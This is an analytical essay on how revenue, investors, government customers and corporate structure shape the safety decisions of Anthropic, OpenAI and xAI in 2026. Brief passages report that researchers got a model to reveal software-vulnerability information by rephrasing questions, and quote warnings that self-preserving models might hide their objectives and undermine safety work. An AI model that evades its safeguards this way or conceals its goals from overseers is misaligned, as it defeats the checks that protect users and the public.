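A developer can reduce this kind of conflict by selling different versions of a model to different customers. Anthropic first offered Mythos to cybersecurity professionals through Project Glasswing. It now sells Fable to everyone but still limits Mythos, including version 5.2, to approved partners. It therefore gives up only some sales of its strongest hacking tools, and ordinary business customers can still buy a very capable model.

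OpenAI made a similar choice in April 2026 with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer requests about software flaws. It offered the model to security workers who had verified their identity. It also warned that it might restrict customers with zero data retention, because it would see less of what they were doing. Both companies had therefore recognized that a customer's privacy can hide an attack.

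AI companies keep checking customers after they sign up. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors stricter enforcement could slow its sales, because rule-breaking customers supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. Fried (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that some outside experts think much of that money came from distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and using the answers to train another one. If those experts are right, closing the accounts also protects Anthropic from cheaper copies of Claude, so even a company with no interest in safety would have reason to close them.

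### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's refusal to change its terms for the US military is the clearest case of a frontier developer risking revenue to keep a commitment. The company signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two limits, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes from a later court opinion as bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

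In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24, the same day Anthropic published the safety policy that dropped its duty to pause, and gave the company until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology.

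On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. On March 6, the department ordered its removal within 180 days (by September 2). The order ended a contract and also restricted what defence contractors could use for Pentagon work. A manufacturer that preferred Claude might have to keep it out of its military projects or choose another model.

#### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the night of February 27. It said it had three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But its contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes", the kind of language Anthropic had rejected. After criticism, OpenAI added a clearer ban on domestic surveillance in early March. Altman conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

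| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The system may not independently direct weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, consistent with existing law |
| Use within the law | Allowed except where the two limits apply | Allowed, subject to the limits above |

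The weapons clauses differ most. Department policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A weapon that met the policy could therefore comply with OpenAI's clause but violate Anthropic's. OpenAI said its contract referred to the rules in force when it signed, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limits. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters, and involve staff with security clearances. These measures could give OpenAI more control than a written ban alone, but the public can't check how they work on classified systems.

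#### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco largely sided with the company. The judge found that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in the other case, which concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a danger. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk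 designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two decisions can both stand because they concern different laws. Together they mean that the government may not punish a company for its opinions, but may treat its control over its own product as a reason to exclude the company. Any developer that updates its models or enforces a usage policy has some such control.

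#### What the refusal cost

The contract was small next to Anthropic's other sales. Replacing the full $200 million would take about 830,000 people paying $20 a month for a year. The designation was a greater threat. In March, Anthropic's finance chief told the San Francisco court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic was asking for the court's protection, so it had reason to emphasize the possible loss.

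Losses on that scale are hard to see in Anthropic's results. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times its total for 2025, and the share of businesses paying for Claude rose during the dispute. Some customers may still have left or spent less than they otherwise would have. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

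#### Principle, publicity or overreach

Anthropic's supporters say that it risked its business for a principle, and the timing supports them. Officials had threatened the supply-chain label before the company refused. The refusal is informative because of the harm the company expected when it decided, and it could not have known in February that Claude would top the app charts two days after the refusal. But the refusal shows only that Anthropic would risk a great deal for two specific limits. The company accepted many other military uses and had trouble seeing what the military did with its models.

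Anthropic may have gained more in reputation than it lost in sales, since it won many new consumers and lost only a small contract. But nobody has separated the effect of the dispute from the effect of better models, and the legal fight continues. Even if the dispute proved very profitable, that would not show that Anthropic refused for publicity. It would make a similar refusal more attractive to other companies, although they have also seen how the government responded.

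The third view is that a private supplier should not set limits for an elected government. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's managers. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, approves of the ruling, arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon buy from someone else, because a commander shouldn't discover during an operation that a contractor objects to it.

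That argument is weaker as a reason to force a company to sell on any terms. Anthropic wasn't stopping the government from using another model, and OpenAI was ready to supply one. "Any lawful use" is also a less reassuring limit where lawmakers haven't caught up with the technology. For example, an agency might lawfully buy many commercial datasets about Americans, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. Congress is a better place than a contract to settle whether that should be legal, but until it acts, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles to such profiling.

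### How large customers limit a company's power to refuse

The Pentagon had unusual power over Anthropic because it was part of the government as well as a customer. It brought in much less revenue than several private customers. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. That was about $550 million each, nearly three times the maximum value of the whole Pentagon contract. On financial grounds alone, a threat to leave from either customer would have been harder to ignore than one from the Pentagon.

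Anthropic has since come to rely less on any single customer, and none supplied more than 10 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers outside the top five brought in 79 percent of third-quarter revenue, according to the investment research site Sacra. The five largest therefore paid about $3.6 billion, an average of roughly $700 million each.

Losing a business or government customer could hurt Anthropic quickly. Many customers pay by use and have made no multi-year commitment, Fried notes, while Anthropic has promised to pay for computing capacity whether it needs it or not. But refusing a customer costs little when Anthropic has more customers than it can serve, because it can sell the freed capacity to someone else. If demand falls, Anthropic would be left paying for idle chips.

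Anthropic's growth also depends on keeping existing customers happy. Sacra puts its net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much as they had then. A safeguard that annoys a customer can therefore cost Anthropic far more than that customer currently spends.

The cloud companies also have power over Anthropic because Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in it and supply its computing, in addition to running the marketplaces that bring in nearly half of its revenue. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Amazon researchers reportedly found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities from it by rephrasing a question. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon took this finding to the White House before the government acted against the model. Amazon exposed a weak safeguard in this case, but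 it could also press for a looser one, and Anthropic could not easily stop selling through it.

Customers that each spend less can have similar influence if they all want the same thing. Eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks helped Anthropic design its replacement for the retention rule. Anthropic says it also consulted a quarter of the 100 largest US companies by revenue and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. If Anthropic had kept its original rule, it would have risked losing much of the business from regulated industries to OpenAI.

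## Valuation, investors and stock market listing

Investors, like large customers, can lose money when Anthropic delays a model or tightens a safeguard. In May 2026, private investors put $65 billion into the company at a $965 billion valuation. On November 18, Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). The price gave it a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the second-highest for any new listing, after SpaceX's $1.77 trillion in June, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

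The price was about 22 times Anthropic's annualized July to September revenue, so it makes sense only if sales keep growing. For an investor to earn 10 percent a year for five years, the company would have to be worth about $2.4 trillion at the end of that period. If it were then valued at six times annual revenue, it would need revenue of about $400 billion, roughly six times the present rate.

### How the share price affects safety decisions

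Growth requires computing capacity, which Anthropic has to reserve years ahead. Amodei said in December 2025 that too little capacity could send customers to competitors, while too much could leave the company unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of possible outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If so, the company should still be able to pay its bills after a short delay, but outsiders haven't seen the forecasts behind that scenario.

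Much of Anthropic's computing cost would stay the same if its sales stalled. It has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total for capacity as they deliver it, whether or not it uses that capacity (Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Its customers have committed to buying far less from it, with about $10.8 billion of contracted purchases still to come in June (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

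Fixed costs helped Anthropic while its sales were rising. Zinner (2026) calculates in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that computing and infrastructure cost about twice the company's revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 55 percent of it a year later. That share would rise again if sales stopped growing while new capacity kept arriving.

A lower share price also reduces what staff earn, because many of them own shares. Each of the seven founders holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so a 10 percent fall would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which weakens their personal motive. But the charities that receive the shares will have more to spend if the price rises, as will Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, which holds shares worth about $70 billion at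 the offer price.

The share price also determines how much of the company Anthropic must sell to raise more money. Raising $50 billion takes about 600 million new shares at $83 each, but about 910 million at $55, which leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. A manager deciding whether to delay a model therefore has to consider staff and future investors as well as lost sales.

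### What a three-month delay would cost

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, an increase of $5.4 billion. In the table's scenario, a delayed model stops growth for one quarter, and growth then resumes at its old pace. The table compares the revenue lost over the next four quarters with the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the same period.

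| Growth without the delay | Revenue without the delay | Revenue with the delay | Revenue lost | Loss as a share of commitments due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.7 billion a quarter | $94.8 billion | $84.0 billion | $10.8 billion | 15% |
| $5.4 billion a quarter | $121.8 billion | $100.2 billion | $21.6 billion | 31% |
| 47 percent a quarter | $193.6 billion | $131.9 billion | $61.7 billion | 87% |

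The middle row is closest to recent results. The bottom row requires Anthropic to repeat its third-quarter percentage growth four times, which is unlikely because its October run rate already pointed to slower growth.

Serving fewer requests would save the company some money. In the first half of the year, answering customers' requests cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. On that basis, the loss in the middle row falls from $21.6 billion to about $18 billion.

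The actual cost could be lower than in the example, since Anthropic would keep selling its existing models and might still win customers with them. It could be higher if customers switched to a rival and never came back.

An $18 billion loss is only about 1.2 percent of a $1.5 trillion valuation. Investors might react much more strongly if they took the delay as a sign that growth had slowed for good. A 10 percent fall in the share price would reduce the company's value by $150 billion, about eight times the direct loss. In Gan's race model, a company that waits alone loses about 2.75 percent of its expected value each month, or about $41 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion.

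### Why ample cash makes delay affordable

The high valuation also gave Anthropic the money to survive a delay. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its public sale and a simultaneous private sale together raised $119.5 billion. The company will keep about $117 billion of that after fees and payments to selling shareholders, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

This, plus the cash, short-term investments and credit it had in September, gives Anthropic roughly $260 billion, about 14 times the $18 billion loss in the example. The total would cover more than three years of commitments at the current $70.7 billion a year, but only a little over two years at the higher average Anthropic expects through 2030.

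The accounts don't make clear whether Anthropic's business makes money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will burn billions of dollars in its first years after listing. Anthropic also reported a $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, but most of that was an accounting loss on notes that investors could convert into shares, because the notes rose in value along with the company. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

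Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, Rijo reports. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic announced its six-week training delay on November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading. The timing suggests that a listing doesn't prevent a short delay, though the new cash made this one easier to afford. A company with less cash might have had to choose between a delay and paying its suppliers. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, commentator Sharma (2026) suggests that investors apply a harder test and ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

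### What Anthropic told investors

In its S-1, Anthropic describes its public purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must weigh that purpose against profit, so investors know that Anthropic may sometimes accept lower profits, but not how much it would give up. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) concluded that the wording left the company "wiggle room".

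Anthropic is more specific, warning that misaligned or self-preserving systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Claude writes much of the company's code and increasingly does its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. Anthropic also says that models have become better at hiding their objectives and that its ability to measure alignment may decline. Nolan quotes a further warning that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. Investors therefore cannot count on insurance to protect the company or compensate the victims.

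Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as confirming that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only with the rest of the industry. Anthropic made a brief exception a month later when it delayed training.

Mowshowitz also identifies "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as Anthropic's core business plan. He says Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. The legal speed limit that Amodei later proposed is compatible with this plan if the limit applies to every developer. Without such a law, Anthropic could lose its business by holding back in this area, according to what it has told shareholders.

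### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate financial ownership from control.

| Who | Shares | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | One Class F share, held through a company they own, plus ordinary shares | The Class F share has 50.1 percent of the general vote, enough to elect three of the seven directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One Class T share | It elects four directors and can generally remove them |
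| Employees | Class E shares | They vote on a few special matters |
| Public investors | Class A shares | They share the other 49.9 percent of the general vote with other holders of ordinary shares |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | Class N shares | They have no vote except where the law requires one |

Anthropic's public investors can't replace its managers if a safety decision hurts profits. The company told investors they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The founders lose control only if fewer than three of the seven remain at the company for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This control protects the founders from shareholder pressure whether they want to delay a model or rush its release.

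The trust is supposed to hold the founders to the company's mission. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would start with one of five board seats and later gain a majority. The trustees, who choose their own successors, include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security research group. Mowshowitz thinks they are well suited to overseeing a company but less so to judging AI safety.

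The trust has no direct power over daily decisions. To stop a release that managers supported, it would normally have to persuade the directors it had elected, or replace them. The board could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This might work in a dispute lasting months, but it would be a slow way to stop an imminent release.

The trust can also lose its majority when one of its seats is empty. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found that one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie if he had no conflict of interest. If the three trust-appointed directors had opposed a release and the vote had tied, Amodei could therefore have decided the matter himself.

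Before the listing, the company's charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust, although the separate trust agreement was secret and may have included one. The new structure does give them a way, and Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. Employees might use that power to defend safety, but they would also own shares whose price could fall if the trust blocked a major model.

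Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told *The Verge* that the trust and the founders are "the ones who actually have governance power" (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*). Outsiders therefore have to rely on a small group. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas called the choice of trustees a gamble on their character and noted that the founders had helped pick the first trustees.

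Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, before a slight dilution from extra shares sold in the offering. Neither can vote those shares on ordinary matters. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell Anthropic chips or computing directly or through partners, also bought shares in the private sale. When Anthropic grows, they gain from both their sales and their shares. Zinner found that some of them have contractual rights over financing, deliveries and unpaid rent, but found no evidence that they had used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

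### What shareholders can do in court

Investors who can't win a vote can still sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and mission, but in a private company, Delaware law requires them to own at least 2 percent of the shares. At the May valuation, 2 percent of Anthropic was worth more than $19 billion.

Once a company is listed, shareholders can bring a case if they hold shares worth $2 million, or 2 percent of the shares if that is less. At $83 each, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. A modest investment fund can now bring a case that only a few very large holders could have brought before the listing.

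A shareholder who sued would still find it difficult to win. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. A court would probably accept either a three-month delay or an on-time release if the decision was well documented. A shareholder could also sue the company for being too cautious. People harmed by a model can't enforce this duty unless they own enough shares, though they may have other legal claims.

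### OpenAI under its foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a commercial arm in 2019 to raise money. It capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times what they put in.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the company and can appoint and remove every director. Ending the cap gave investors more to gain from growth. The restructuring also gave the foundation a large financial stake in the business it is supposed to control.

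OpenAI's safeguards are stronger than Anthropic's in one important respect. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. OpenAI also agreed that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters, whereas Anthropic's directors have to balance the two.

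The people who hold these powers may be reluctant to use them. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that in their position it would be hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

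OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal power can fail when employees and investors oppose its use. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Nearly all employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. A later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns. Many employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that money at risk, though they may have supported him for other reasons. A committee that halted a major release today could face the same pressure from staff with much more money at stake.

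In June 2026, Axios expected OpenAI to publish its own S-1 before Anthropic set its share price. OpenAI was still private in early December. Altman had blamed the delay on unfinished safety work, but slow revenue growth would also have made 2026 a bad time to sell shares.

### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI was also a public benefit corporation when Musk founded it in 2023, but it had given up that status by May 2024. It is now part of SpaceX, a listed company that Musk controls. No outside trust or foundation is known to have the power to stop a Grok release.

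| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Listed public benefit corporation | Private public benefit corporation | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed company |
| Who chooses the directors | The trust chooses four and the founders three | The foundation chooses all of them | SpaceX shareholders, with Musk in control |
| Outside body that can halt a release | None directly, though the trust can act through directors | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | None known |

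SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses would soften the effect of a delay to Grok on its share price, but also the effect of a safety failure. Investors can't buy or sell xAI separately, so SpaceX's share price is a poor measure of what they think of xAI's safety record.

### Does a listing strengthen safety promises?

People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood, including one about safety, or was misleading because it left something out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a false or misleading safety claim caused Anthropic's shares to fall from $83 to $73, buyers of the 1.127 billion shares in the public sale could claim up to about $11 billion, far more than any fine under California's SB 53.

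Regulators can act against false safety claims too. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after a fatal crash. According to the agency, Boeing gave assurances about the plane's safety after an internal review had found a problem with its flight-control system. A frontier developer that told investors a model had passed a test it had failed could face a similar case.

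A risk warning can also be misleading if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook partly because the company had warned that outsiders might misuse people's data when it allegedly knew that one company already had. AI companies therefore have a reason to tell investors about any hacking their models have already done, instead of warning only that it could happen.

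But courts often dismiss investors' lawsuits over vague promises. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), an appeals court held that a health insurer's general statements about its commitment to following the rules were too generic for investors to rely on. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Amodei, before he rang the opening bell on Nasdaq, said "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start. An investor would struggle to prove that false, whereas a statement that every model undergoes a particular test before release would be much easier to check. Legal risk may therefore encourage companies to keep their promises vague.

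The law also gives companies a reason to warn investors about risks, whether or not they reduce them. Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 to risks. These disclosures make it harder for investors to claim later that the company hid those risks, but they do not oblige Anthropic to delay a model or spend more on safety.

Anthropic's November statements about its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress show the value and limits of disclosure. The listing gave the company a strong reason to keep investors up to date, but did not oblige it to stop at the threshold. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, makes a similar point about the company as a whole, arguing that its mission "needs machinery".

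### Whether share prices respond to safety

There is little evidence that carelessness lowers an AI company's share price, though such a drop could penalize the company without a lawsuit. Alphabet's shares fell almost 8 percent on one day in February 2023 after Google's new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error in an advertisement. They fell more than 4 percent on a day in February 2024, shortly after Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people because of embarrassing historical errors. In both cases, investors had reason to worry that Google was falling behind its rivals, so the drops may have had little to do with safety.

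Facebook is a closer parallel. In March 2018, its shares fell about 7 percent on the first trading day after reports that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. But they rose in July 2019 on news that regulators would fine the company about $5 billion. Investors appear to have cared about lost business and stricter rules but considered the fine affordable.

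Anthropic's private valuations don't show how much investors valued safety as opposed to growth. Between the February and May 2026 funding rounds, the company dropped its promise to pause, was in a dispute with the Pentagon and greatly increased its sales. An investor could have approved of any of these, or considered only the sales.

The public sale is slightly more informative. One week after Anthropic disclosed that it had met its acceleration threshold, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share. Investors then paid $83, and the company sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, not counting the additional shares the banks bought. The disclosure didn't deter these investors and may have attracted some of them, since meeting the threshold is a sign of a very powerful product as well as of danger.

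Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic's implied value fell about 4 percent on news that its quarterly revenue growth had slowed to 45 percent. Traders already knew that the company had been through a bad period, so the fall probably understates how much the slowdown mattered to them.

Anthropic's training delay is a better test of whether investors punish caution. Researchers would compare how its share price changed after the announcement with how similar AI companies' shares changed. If Anthropic fell 5 percent while the others fell 3 percent, the extra 2 percentage points would represent about $30 billion of a $1.5 trillion valuation. But a newly listed share can move that much by chance, so researchers would need to study many delays and safety failures before drawing a firm conclusion.
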